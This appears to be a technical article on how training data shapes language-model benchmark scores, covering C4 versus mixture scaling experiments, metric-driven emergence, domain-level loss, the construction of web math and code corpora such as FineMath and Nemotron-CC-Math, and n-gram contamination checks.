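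Size doesn't explain the C4 result either. According to the same constants, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 29.5 billion tokens of the mixture solves about 5% of GSM8K, and the largest C4 model used 22 times as much compute. A model with 480 million parameters trained on 10.3 billion tokens of the mixture reaches 5% on HumanEval, and the largest C4 model used about 200 times as much compute. The C4 models may still have gained some skill too slight for these tests to detect, but over this range extra compute on C4 did not make up for the missing code and mathematics data.

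Nine of the twelve benchmarks don't test code or mathematics, so one general task also fell short of the ten-point mark after training on C4. It was probably WebQuestions. The model trained on the mixture is only about 19 points above chance there, the smallest margin of the nine, and recalling facts depends heavily on what the web text contains. WinoGrande is also plausible, with a margin of about 19.4 points. Training on C4 instead of the mixture seems to have hurt performance on at least one task outside code and mathematics, but the missed threshold doesn't show by how much.

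Averaging the benchmarks, a common shortcut, would have hidden most of this. In a pilot study, Krajewski and colleagues applied their law to the mean of ten scores, including HumanEval, and predicted the results of larger runs with an error of about 2%. They left out any model that scored within five points of chance on any of the ten tests, a rule that would exclude every C4 model. Without that rule, the C4 models' average would have risen with compute because their general scores improved, even though HumanEval contributed nothing to the increase.

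The other shortcut is to use loss on ordinary web text as a stand-in for ability, which can mislead when models were trained on different data. Among models trained on the mixture, loss on C4 text tracked accuracy on general benchmarks almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variation the fit explains) of 0.99 on ARC Challenge and above 0.999 on HellaSwag. The correlation holds because C4 loss and benchmark accuracy improve together when the mixture is fixed and only the scale changes. A model trained on C4 should predict C4 text at least as well as its counterpart trained on the mixture, but it can't solve word problems.

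### Three changes at once

The models in each pair differed only in their training text, so the text must account for the difference in their scores. It is much harder to tell which part of the text was responsible, because the team changed the web pages, the code and the mathematics together. Two options for each of the three make eight possible corpora, and the team trained on two of them.

The difference in web text could by itself affect code and mathematics scores. C4's rules strip out much technical text, while DCLM's classifier, trained to prefer instructions and explanations, may well favour tutorials and worked problems. A model trained only on DCLM text might therefore score above chance on HumanEval without any added source code. It would have been useful to train that model, and another on C4 with the same code and mathematics added. If the C4 model had matched the one trained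 on the full mixture, the choice of web text could hardly matter for these skills.

The effects of code and mathematics are also hard to separate. Source code may help a model with multi-step arithmetic, and OpenMathReasoning, a mathematics dataset that Nvidia released in 2025, contains Python. It has about 540,000 problems, mostly from the Art of Problem Solving forums, with 3.2 million long solutions written by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Another 1.7 million solutions alternate between explanation and Python code. Removing The Stack v2 from such a mixture would therefore not necessarily remove all the code. Experiments that remove one domain at a time can separate the effects, provided the domains don't overlap.

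OpenMathReasoning also resembles GSM8K in form, since both have self-contained questions followed by reasoning and one answer that a program can check. A typical GSM8K question might be "Maya buys three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many are left?" A forum problem might ask how many positive integers *n* up to 100 make *n*² + *n* divisible by 6. (Both questions are invented; the answers are 29 and 66.) The forum problem is much harder. It needs some number theory, and its solution might run to several pages of text and LaTeX, while the pencil question takes two lines of arithmetic.

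A model can fail a GSM8K problem because it can't do arithmetic such as 3 × 12 − 7, or because it has seen too few written solutions to finish one and state an answer. The 10% of OpenMathReasoning in the mixture trains both abilities, while C4 contains little material for either. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 38% on GSM8K comes from mathematical skill and how much from familiarity with the format of written solutions.

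The Apple runs also don't show how ordinary mathematical web pages would have affected the scores. The solutions in OpenMathReasoning come from models far more capable than the ones in this experiment, and training on a stronger model's worked answers differs from training on lecture notes and forum threads. The same share of web mathematics, the kind that OLMo 3 mostly used, would probably raise GSM8K scores by less.

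Training on code is still the most likely explanation for the HumanEval result, since the test requires writing a program and the mixture-trained counterpart of the largest C4 model trained on 20 billion tokens of real programs. It is not known how much of the score would remain without the DCLM text or the Python in the mathematics solutions.

### The form of the law and its constants

Krajewski and colleagues drew two conclusions from the C4 runs that seem to conflict. They took the good fits as a sign that their scaling trends are not limited to one mixture, but they wrote in their discussion of limitations that scaling claims should be understood as "conditional on the specific data mixture and filtering pipeline used".

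The conclusions are compatible because the form of the law carried over to C4, where −ln *Q* also fell as a power of compute, but the team had to fit *A* and α afresh to the C4 scores. A forecast needs these constants as well as the form, and they did not carry over, at least for code and mathematics. With the values from the mixture, the predicted GSM8K score for the largest C4 model would have been 38%, but the model performed at random. Within the mixture, by comparison, the typical error on a larger run was a few per cent of the score.

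Even the claim about the form of the law is weaker for C4 than for the mixture. On the mixture, the team predicted the scores of held-out runs that used up to 6.7 times the compute of the runs used for fitting. The C4 runs stop at the fitting limit of $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, so they show only that the law fits known scores well. This is weaker evidence because a curve can fit known scores better and still predict worse. On the mixture, a more flexible curve had a higher R² than the simple law on the known scores (0.993 against 0.986) but predicted the larger runs less accurately.

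The selection of tasks also makes the law harder to refute. On C4, it was fitted only to tasks where accuracy had risen more than ten points above chance. Scores on GSM8K, HumanEval and LBPP stayed flat at zero, so there was nothing to fit. Those scores don't contradict the formula, because a large enough *A* would keep the predicted score close to zero throughout the range, but they don't support it either. The C4 results therefore support the law only for skills that models learn from C4 well enough to measure.

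In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data on how benchmark performance scales and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely, and they concluded that scaling laws are specific to their context. The Apple results look more regular partly because the team trained all the models with one recipe, fixed the ratio of tokens to parameters for the basic law and dropped scores near chance. Those choices are sensible for finding a regularity, but they also mean that it may not hold across models that differ in all these ways at once.

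The part of the team's warning about filtering is reasonable and a plausible reading of the result, but their experiment doesn't test it. A test would filter the same crawl in two ways, add the same code and mathematics to both versions, and compare the fitted constants. C4 and DCLM do come from different pipelines, but the runs differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of filtering.

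## What a benchmark score near chance shows

The models that Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 scored at chance on code and mathematics. There are three possible explanations. The models may have learned nothing relevant, they may have learned too slowly for any realistic amount of compute to make them useful, or they may have improved steadily without scoring higher because the test gives no credit for nearly correct answers. In the first two cases a developer needs different data, but in the third a somewhat larger training run might raise the score above chance.

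The test alone can't explain the scores near chance, because models of the same size did well on it after training on a mixture that included code and mathematics. But the test can make a moderate difference in skill look like the difference between some skill and none.

### Answers in which every token counts

Suppose a model must get all 50 tokens of an answer right, and gets each one right independently with the same probability. At 90% per token, it produces a correct answer 0.5% of the time. This rises to 7.7% at 95% per token and 60.5% at 99%.

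In general, if the probability per token is *p* and the answer has *L* tokens, the success rate is $Q = p^L$. The loss per token on the answer is $\ell = -\ln p$, so

$$-\ln Q = L\,\ell.$$

If the loss on the answer falls as a power of compute, −ln *Q* does too. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law of this form to their benchmarks, and its constant *A* includes the effect of the answer's length. The table shows a hypothetical family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

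| Relative compute | Loss per token | One-token answers right | 50-token answers right | Expected successes on 164 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.0000002% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.005% | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.7% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 8% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 29% | 47 |

The loss falls by the same proportion at every step, but anyone who tested only the first three models on long answers would probably conclude that those models couldn't do the task.

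Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this calculation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to argue that many reported jumps in ability came from the choice of metric. They were challenging a popular idea from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. This would make the ability impossible to predict from the smaller models.

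Their main test had four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the score required every digit to be right, ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When the team scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance when every digit had to be right.

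"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy. The paper also describes creating a jump deliberately by changing the metric. An image classifier that improved steadily seemed to acquire its skill all at once when it got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

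The arithmetic is rough because errors are not independent and, according to an appendix, one step of the derivation is a very crude approximation. Real tests also accept more answers than exact match does. Many different programs pass the same HumanEval tests, and GSM8K scorers check only the final number. A program can pass with an unusual variable name but may fail with a wrong operator, so usually only some of the tokens in an answer must be right.

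Applying the argument to C4 raises a more basic difficulty, because the argument assumes that loss on the task falls smoothly with scale. That assumption was plausible for GPT-3 and arithmetic, and edit distance confirmed it, but it is in doubt for programs and a model trained on C4. The argument shows only that a flat score can hide progress. Schaeffer's team also said explicitly that they were not ruling out real emergent abilities.

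### Zero successes on HumanEval

If a model's average success rate on HumanEval is *q*, the probability that it solves none of the 164 problems in one attempt each is at most $(1-q)^{164}$. This bound is 0.02% when *q* is 5%, 19% when *q* is 1% and 44% when *q* is 0.5%. A score of zero therefore rules out rates above about 1.8% with 95% confidence, but gives almost no information about rates below 1%.

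If every solution had 50 tokens that all had to be right, a success rate of 1.8% would correspond to 92% accuracy per token, and the 30% estimated for the counterpart of the largest C4 model would correspond to 97.6%. If one model solves 30% of problems and another solves almost none, their accuracies per token could therefore be 98% and 90%, or 98% and 20%.

Making more attempts lowers the limit, but slowly. If a model tried each problem 1,000 times and never succeeded, its average success rate would almost certainly be below 0.002%. Under the 50-token assumption, that still allows a probability of about 80% per token. Measuring the probability the model assigns to a given correct solution takes much less compute.

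In 2025 Schaeffer's team, with one new member, tried both methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested the Pythia family, eight models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. These had trained on up to 300 billion tokens of The Pile, a mixture that includes code and mathematics. The team took 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, let the models make up to 10,000 attempts at each and calculated pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They fitted

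$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E_k + \frac{C_k}{C^{\alpha_k}}$$

where *C* is training compute and the other constants depend on the number of attempts. On GSM8K with one attempt, $E_k$ was about 2, which implies a ceiling of about 14% however large the model. By 100 attempts the ceiling had vanished. The compute exponent also rose, from 0.12 for one attempt to 0.38 for 10,000. On MATH, even 10,000 attempts left $E_k$ at about 0.45, which implies a ceiling of 64%. A fitted plateau may thus reflect the number of attempts allowed as well as the model.

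When *k* is large, chance level on GSM8K is no longer close to zero, because the answers are numbers and can be guessed. A program that picked random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 would have a 9.5% chance of hitting a given answer in that range within 100 attempts, and would almost certainly hit it within 10,000. This is less of a problem for code, because random text almost never forms a working program.

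The team also predicted pass rates from the probability each model assigned to the benchmark's own worked solutions. On GSM8K, the constants in this solution law stabilized even when the team fitted them only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest. The constants in the compute law stabilized only with models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute. On MATH, by contrast, the compute law's exponent stabilized with models within a factor of about 1,000, and the solution law's exponent only within a factor of about 100. The solution law's final predictions were no more accurate overall than the compute law's. Still, the GSM8K result suggests that the probability of a correct solution is informative even for models too weak to solve many problems. Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling, since a problem has many valid solutions and the benchmark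 supplies only one. All their models were trained on The Pile, so the relationship may differ for models trained on C4.

### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice scorer compares the probabilities of the options, so the score depends on the wrong options too. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.002, and a larger model gives them 0.01 and 0.02. The correct answer has become ten times as likely, but both models get the question wrong.

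Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, compared ways of scoring five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. On ARC Challenge, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40% when they divided that answer's probability by the total for all the options. Marking each answer only as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

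The reason is that larger models usually give more probability to the wrong options as well, by amounts that vary greatly from question to question. The team also tried the Brier score, a smoother metric that adds up the squared differences between the probabilities assigned to the options and the correct values of 0 or 1. It also depends on the wrong options, and it did not restore the correlation with compute.

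The probability a model assigns to correct answers is therefore easier to predict than accuracy but harder to interpret. That probability may rise simply because the model has become better at predicting the style of exam answers. Bits per byte on correct answers, which the OLMo 3 team used for small models, has the same problem, so some of the improvement it measures may be unrelated to the skill being tested.

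### Loss thresholds

There is also evidence that some flat stretches are real. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on a single corpus. The corpus was four parts English to one part Chinese, and code made up 10% of the English part. On eight of twelve benchmarks, including HellaSwag and TriviaQA, scores rose from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the size of the model.

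Difficulty seems a better explanation than format. RACE, a reading comprehension test, uses prompts much like MMLU's, but scores on it rose smoothly. The answers to RACE questions are in the passage, while MMLU requires outside knowledge.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the choice of metric caused the flat stretch. On MMLU and C-Eval, the flat stretch remained when they used the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argued that this wasn't learning. When the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75 without having learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of skill, and the models did not reach one until they crossed the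 threshold.

This is a good reply for multiple choice but a weaker one for mathematics, because the GSM8K results use only exact match. A long answer usually needs every step to be right, so exact-match scores could show the same flat stretch even if the underlying skill has no threshold.

The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to C4 either. Du and colleagues point out that losses on different corpora are not directly comparable. A model can reach a loss of 2.2 on C4 by getting better at predicting news and shopping pages.

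Later reviews do not settle the dispute. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), smoother metrics remove some jumps but not all. In some experiments, runs that differ only in random seed split into two groups, one with the skill and one without. A gradual rise in the average can hide sudden changes in individual runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

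### Loss measured domain by domain

Loss on particular kinds of text measures the effect of a corpus more directly. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures this loss on 546 domains of English text and code, such as individual Reddit forums, academic fields and programming languages. They trained six models with one billion parameters, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus. C4, RefinedWeb and mC4-en (the English part of a later corpus built with C4's methods) came only from Common Crawl. The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma also included code, academic papers and other sources.

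All six models had the same architecture and tokenizer. The results are in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. These are the most extreme figures for the web-only models, along with one ordinary figure for comparison.

| Training corpus | Test text | Perplexity | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Academic papers in RedPajama (arXiv) | 391,171 | 12.9 |
| C4 | Academic papers in Dolma (peS2o) | 14 | 2.6 |
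| RefinedWeb | Max, a programming language for music | 21,652 | 10.0 |
| mC4-en | Max | 1,409 | 7.3 |

The first two rows use the same model and cover overlapping subject matter. The main difference is that the RedPajama version contains a lot of LaTeX, so the problem is the notation rather than the science.

The C4 model's perplexity of 391,171 is almost eight times that of a model that gives every token equal probability. The tokenizer has about 50,000 tokens, so such a model would have a perplexity of about 50,000 on any text. One likely cause of the C4 model's result is the curly-bracket rule. LaTeX is full of curly brackets, but they almost never occur in C4, so training pushes their probability towards zero.

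More training did not reliably help. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains and the mC4-en model on 43. The other four models together had only six such cases. Some of these domains were not technical, because C4's list of obscene words also removes ordinary discussions of sex and dating. RefinedWeb was also web-only but rarely caused this decline, so its filters may have kept material that C4's removed. A model might therefore get worse at some kinds of text while its benchmark score stays flat.

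The figures for Max don't show how well these models predict Python, which uses far fewer brackets. Across the 100 programming languages in the benchmark, the three web-only models generally had higher and more erratic perplexity than the others. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because some models may have trained on the test files. Magnusson and colleagues removed training documents that overlapped with the test text, but they didn't do this for code because short lines recur in so many programs.

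They also warn against treating a good fit to a domain as skill in it. In a separate analysis, about 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss. In code, many of the most common tokens are likely to be spaces, brackets and keywords. A model could lower its loss on code considerably by learning the layout of programs without learning which operator a calculation needs. They compared perplexity with results on eight tests, none of which involved writing code or solving mathematics problems.

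### Measurements for a model trained on C4

Three measurements would separate the explanations. All of them can use models that already exist, provided the models cover a wide range of sizes.

| Measurement as models grow | Nothing relevant learned | Learning too slow | Test hides progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on correct programs and worked solutions | Falls only on layout and common words | Falls slowly | Falls steadily |
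| Preference for a correct program over one with a single error | About 50% of pairs | Slightly above 50%, rising slowly | Well above 50%, rising |
| Success within 1,000 attempts | None | Very rare | Rare at first, then rising quickly |

The second measurement is the most informative because only one token has to be right. For a function that should add 20% tax to a price, the test compares the probability of `return price * 1.2` with that of `return price + 1.2`. A companion problem would ask for a fixed charge of 1.2, which makes the second line correct. Without the companion, a model could do well just by preferring the more common operator. With matched pairs, chance level is 50%, and a few thousand pairs would reveal even a small preference for the correct line.

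The first measurement helps to distinguish slow learning from hidden progress because it shows how fast the loss is falling. For example, two families of models trained on C4 might each have a largest model that scores zero on HumanEval and has a loss of 0.5 per token on correct programs. If a solution had 50 tokens and all of them had to be right, the loss would have to fall to about 0.08 before the success rate reached 1.8%. If each tenfold increase in compute had lowered the first family's loss by 10%, reaching 0.08 at that rate would take more than 17 further tenfold increases, which is impossible in practice. If each had lowered the second family's loss by 40%, fewer than four more would be enough. Extrapolations this long are crude, but the two cases are so far apart that even a large error would not make them hard to distinguish.

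The existing evidence suggests that the C4 models have a real deficit, but that the benchmarks exaggerate it. The strict scoring of HumanEval and GSM8K could hide much of the models' partial skill. But Paloma, which does not use that scoring, also found a severe gap, at least for LaTeX. It is still unclear how much Python skill the models have. C4 contains many explanations of programming and some stray lines of code, and scores near zero are compatible with anything from no skill to writing programs that are nearly right.

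## Recovering mathematics and code from the web

Text extraction often removes equations and code before any filter runs, so teams that want them usually return to the original HTML and build a separate corpus. OpenWebMath is an early open corpus of this kind, and counts of its size range from 12 to 15 billion tokens. Its larger successors FineMath, MegaMath and Nemotron-CC-Math all drew on its pages.

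### Finding and extracting the pages

The order of the steps depends largely on how much compute each one takes. Extractors that handle equations well are too slow to run on all of Common Crawl, but a classifier can't pick out the mathematical pages until their text has been extracted. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaMath*, solved this by extracting the text twice. They first converted MathML, KaTeX and Unicode symbols in the HTML into LaTeX. They then extracted rough text from each page with Resiliparse, the faster extractor, selected the mathematical pages with a fastText classifier, and removed duplicates. They ran the slower Trafilatura and a second classifier only on the remaining pages.

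The first classifier was trained on a million OpenWebMath pages and a million random ones. Its F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed pages and false alarms) was above 90% on more pages of the same kind, but only 81.8% on research papers, forums, encyclopedia articles and textbooks. Cleaning up the input text and adjusting the training raised the lower score to 98.8%. The second classifier's positive examples also included worked solutions, and models trained on the pages it selected did clearly better. But GSM8K and MATH also require worked solutions, so this choice made the corpus more similar to those tests.

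Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried a classifier for Nemotron-CC-Math but abandoned it because mathematics is so rare on the web. For example, if 100 of 10,000 pages are mathematical, a classifier that finds 90 of them and wrongly accepts 1% of the others will accept 99 non-mathematical pages, more than half of its total. The team instead collected the URLs of pages in earlier mathematics corpora, including FineMath and MegaMath, and fetched 230 million pages again from 98 crawls.

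The Nemotron-CC-Math pipeline opened each page in Lynx, a plain-text browser that keeps the indentation of code and the layout of equations. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, then removed the menus and rewrote all the notation as LaTeX. The team had GPT-5.1 grade 100 pages that also appear in the other corpora, on scales from 0 to 3. Nemotron-CC-Math scored 2.55 for preserving mathematics, against 2.31 for FineMath, and 3 for code, against 2.5. It was slightly less faithful to the rest of the page (2.44 against 2.63) because Phi-4 sometimes condenses or rewords. The grader used Lynx's output as the original, which probably favoured Nemotron-CC-Math.

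Ma and colleagues found a way to apply a language model's decisions to the whole crawl that requires running the model on only 0.4% of pages. Pages on a website usually share a template, so the team sorted 300 billion pages into 1.2 billion groups and planned to run the model on one page from each. Their method turns the model's decisions on that page into simple rules for the rest of the group.

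### FineMath's two rounds of scoring

In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) describe how they built FineMath for a Hugging Face model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had first tried OpenWebMath and InfiMM-WebMath, a corpus of 40 billion tokens, and were disappointed with both. The two corpora were small, and they contained too many advanced papers and too few problems solved step by step. The team built a replacement in five steps:

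1. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large language model, rated pages from FineWeb on a 3-point scale, and a small classifier learned to reproduce its ratings.
2. The team listed every website with at least ten pages rated 2 or higher, and added sites with at least ten pages in OpenWebMath or InfiMM-WebMath.
3. They went back to Common Crawl for the pages of those sites and extracted them with OpenWebMath's software, which keeps LaTeX. This gave 7.1 billion pages and 6.5 trillion tokens.
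4. A second classifier, trained in the same way, rated these pages on a 5-point scale.
5. The team removed duplicates, pages in other languages and pages that overlapped with GSM8K, MATH or MMLU.

Both scales are cumulative, so a page earns each point on top of the last.

| Points | 3-point scale | 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some mathematical content | Some mathematical content, even among advertisements or unit conversions |
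| 2 | Logical reasoning about mathematics | A mathematical topic, even if badly written or too advanced |
| 3 | Clear step-by-step solutions, up to early undergraduate level | Problem solving or reasoning, even without the steps |
| 4 | | Clear step-by-step solutions at a suitable level, as in a textbook or tutorial |
| 5 | | Outstanding, very detailed teaching material for school mathematics |

A research paper in number theory would probably get 2 or 3 points on the longer scale, while the short algebra solution from the earlier example would get about 4. FineWeb would have discarded that solution because most of its lines are short. FineMath could recover it because its third step fetches pages from a good site whether or not FineWeb kept them.

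FineMath3+ keeps pages with at least 3 points and has 34 billion tokens. FineMath4+ requires at least 4 points and has 10 billion tokens, which come from about one in a thousand of the pages the team extracted.

To compare math corpora, Ben Allal and colleagues started from a SmolLM2 checkpoint trained on three trillion tokens, mostly from the web. For each corpus, they continued training on 60 billion tokens from it and 40 billion from the earlier mixture, while reducing the learning rate to zero. The model trained on InfiMM-WebMath peaked at 14% on GSM8K, and the one trained on OpenWebMath peaked at 10%. The model trained on FineMath4+ scored twice as high as the InfiMM-WebMath model on GSM8K, or about 28%, and six times as high on MATH.

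The sixfold gain is less dramatic than it sounds because the baseline score must have been very low. The finished SmolLM2, which trained on FineMath4+ in its last stage, reached only 11.6% on MATH. If FineMath4+ gave a similar result in the test, InfiMM-WebMath's score was about 2%. With a score that low, solving a few more problems changes the ratio sharply, so the increase of roughly ten percentage points is a better measure.

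The team also applied the second classifier to InfiMM-WebMath itself. The pages that scored at least 4 points, which held 8.5 billion tokens, were better training data than the whole corpus of 40 billion. This gain came from choosing pages with worked steps rather than from better extraction or more mathematics, because the smaller corpus is a selection from the larger one.

### Deduplication of mathematical pages

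FineMath's MinHash deduplication is lenient, which helps keep worked solutions that share a template. It uses a single group of ten fingerprints, so it has only a 35% chance of flagging two pages that are 90% alike as duplicates. MegaMath uses 11 such groups, which raises the chance to 99%.

Zhou and colleagues tested several settings for removing similar pages from the 2014 crawls, training on 55 billion tokens each time. The best setting left 26 billion tokens and gave an average of 19.4 on five mathematics benchmarks. Settings that left 16 billion and 30 billion tokens gave averages of 17.3 and 17.6. Because every run used 55 billion tokens, the smaller corpora were also repeated more often, so the experiment doesn't isolate the harm done by removing similar pages.

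### MegaMath and Nemotron-CC-Math compared

| Corpus | Extraction | Web tokens | Strictest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath | OpenWebMath's software | 34 billion | 10 billion |
| MegaMath | Equations converted to LaTeX, then Trafilatura | 264 billion | 15 billion, reworked by language models |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | Lynx, then Phi-4 | 133 billion | 52 billion |

MegaMath also includes 28 billion tokens of code from repositories and 64.5 billion of synthetic text, for a total of 371 billion. This size comes with some loss of quality. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found documents in the reworked subset that repeat a sentence such as "The angle will be calculated and displayed" for pages. One of these documents has a score of 0.99 for mathematical content.

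The same team compared the corpora on an eight-billion-parameter Nvidia model already trained on nine trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics. They continued training for 100 or 300 billion tokens, of which the tested corpus made up 30%. All scores are percentages.

| Mathematics corpus | Total tokens | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 100 billion | 29.2 | 71.4 | 37.1 | 53.1 |
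| MegaMath, reworked subset | 100 billion | 34.0 | 73.5 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
| FineMath4+ | 100 billion | 35.8 | 76.0 | 37.8 | 53.4 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ | 100 billion | 40.6 | 76.3 | 38.9 | 53.5 |
| OpenWebMath | 300 billion | 34.2 | 76.4 | 38.3 | 52.2 |
| MegaMath, all web pages | 300 billion | 31.6 | 78.2 | 36.3 | 53.1 |
| FineMath3+ | 300 billion | 34.6 | 79.5 | 37.8 | 57.6 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 300 billion | 44.2 | 80.1 | 40.3 | 56.2 |

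Nemotron-CC-Math beats FineMath by 4.8 and 9.6 points on MATH but by less than one point on GSM8K. Better extraction would explain this difference, because MATH problems are full of LaTeX, while GSM8K uses ordinary sentences and numbers that any extractor keeps. But Phi-4 also converts every equation in Nemotron-CC-Math to the notation that MATH uses, so the model trained on it may simply be more familiar with that notation.

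Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report an advantage of up to 14.3 points on MBPP+, which runs the MBPP programs against more tests, but this figure overstates the gains in code. It depends on a strange result for FineMath3+, which scores 57.6% on MBPP but 29.2% on MBPP+. The other corpora lose only 13 to 15 points on the stricter version at this budget, and FineMath3+ scores slightly higher than they do on MBPP itself. The improvement of 2 to 4 points on HumanEval is more believable, and the team attributes it to the 4.3 million documents in Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ that contain intact code.

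Corpus size made less difference here than the token counts suggest. The 100-billion-token runs used 30 billion tokens of mathematics regardless of the corpus. They made about three passes through FineMath4+ and less than one through Nemotron-CC-Math-4+, so the larger corpus's size could help only by providing more varied text.

In a further experiment, the team had four language models clean the same sample of seven million documents. The resulting scores ranged from 36.6% to 40.6% on MATH and from 73.9% to 80.0% on GSM8K. Either the style of the cleaned text matters a lot or the scores vary considerably from run to run. Either way, a lead of a few points on one benchmark is weak evidence that a corpus is better.

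### Code from repositories and web pages

Most code for pretraining comes from public repositories, where files are already plain text with their indentation intact. But many of these files are copies, configuration files or fragments that make no sense alone, so filtering starts with simple checks. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), for example, screens code files for valid syntax, length and duplication. It then grades them on criteria such as the richness of their algorithms and uses higher-graded files more often in training.

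Ben Allal and colleagues built Stack-Edu by applying FineMath's approach to code. They started with about 450 billion tokens from the 15 largest programming languages in the training corpus of StarCoder2, an open code model. A large language model rated samples from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching programming. Files received a third point if they were well structured, had some comments and introduced important concepts, and a fourth if they were self-contained, like a school exercise or a tutorial. The team trained one classifier per language and generally kept files with at least 3 points, which left about 125 billion tokens.

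They tested the result by continuing SmolLM2's training on 200 billion tokens of code, split equally among the languages. The scores are for HumanEval in Python and its translations into the other three languages.

| Language | Tokens before filtering | Tokens after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 50.6 billion | 21.8 billion | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| C++ | 69.7 billion | 16.0 billion | 16.7% | 24.8% |
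| JavaScript | 45.3 billion | 11.1 billion | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| Java | 45.6 billion | 42.1 billion | 17.6% | 22.7% |

Both versions used the same amount of code, so the gains come from the choice of files. Java's score rose as much as Python's, which is odd because the team used a lower threshold for Java and kept 92% of its text, but less than half of the Python text. Perhaps the discarded Java was exceptionally bad, but more likely the better files in other languages helped with Java too. The ratings also favour short, self-contained, well-explained programs like the exercises in HumanEval, so a test on large, messy codebases might show a smaller gain.

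Web pages are another source of code, and they surround it with explanations. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) introduced Nemotron-CC-Code, a corpus of 428 billion tokens made by running web pages that contain code through a modified version of the Lynx and Phi-4 pipeline. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model that trained on this corpus three times, and the repetition made the corpus the largest source of code in the first phase.

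It's less clear that such pages teach programming better than repositories do. Li, Gardner and colleagues found that web pages with code did not improve the HumanEval scores of models trained from scratch. They suspect that source code has an advantage because HumanEval's questions are unfinished programs.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

A corpus built from forums and homework sites is likely to contain some benchmark questions, and a model that has memorised the answers will seem better at mathematics than it is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that earlier work found signs that parts of popular benchmarks were in the pretraining data of several models, including early versions of Qwen.

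The usual precaution is to search the training data for n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words) that also appear in the test questions, most often with *n* = 13. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a typical procedure. It converts the test questions to lower case, removes very common words, lists every sequence of 13 consecutive words in what remains, and drops standard phrases such as exam instructions. It then searches the training data for the remaining sequences.

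The check can easily miss a question whose wording has changed slightly. For example, the invented question "Maya buys three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many are left?" has 15 words and so contains three 13-word sequences. If a web page has the same question about Tom, two of the sequences still match and the program finds it. If the page has "pens" instead of "pencils", none of them match, because the changed word is part of all three, even though the answer is still 29. Removing common words can make this worse. Without "of", "and", "how" and "are", the question has only 11 words, too few for a 13-word sequence.

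Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by joining each question to its solution before searching, so that short questions had enough words. They removed about 0.01% of MegaMath's 215 million documents, which is more than 20,000 documents and far more than the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. Ben Allal and colleagues combined the 13-word search with a second test, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. This avoids removing pages that only share a stock phrase with a question.

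*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) points out that the search misses translated test questions completely. Templates are a subtler problem. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a training set modelled on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A 10-word filter removed the test's own prompts but kept the reusable patterns underlying them. A thousand arithmetic word problems about buying boxes and giving some away would also pass the filter, and would help a model answer the pencil question.

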